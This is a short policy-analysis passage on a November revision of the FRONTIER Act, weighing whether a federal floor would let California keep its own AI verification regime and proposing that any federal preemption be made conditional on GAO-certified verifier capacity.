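The November revision of the FRONTIER Act appears to change direction. Under the federal floor that Hashim and colleagues describe, California could probably require its own verification and keep it running if the federal system broke down. This depends on the exact wording, because a bill can set a floor on some subjects and still bar state action on others. A floor also doesn't give states money or engineers. California has yet to designate a verifier, so it could not currently take over from a failed federal one.

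If Congress bars state rules on verification, it could make the bar conditional. The bar would take effect only after the Government Accountability Office confirmed that the federal office was staffed and that at least two verifiers could do each kind of test. It would lapse if any large developer went more than ninety days without a working verifier. This would give states a reason to keep a few experts of their own, and a federal supervisor that was slow to complete a withdrawal would risk losing its exclusive authority.
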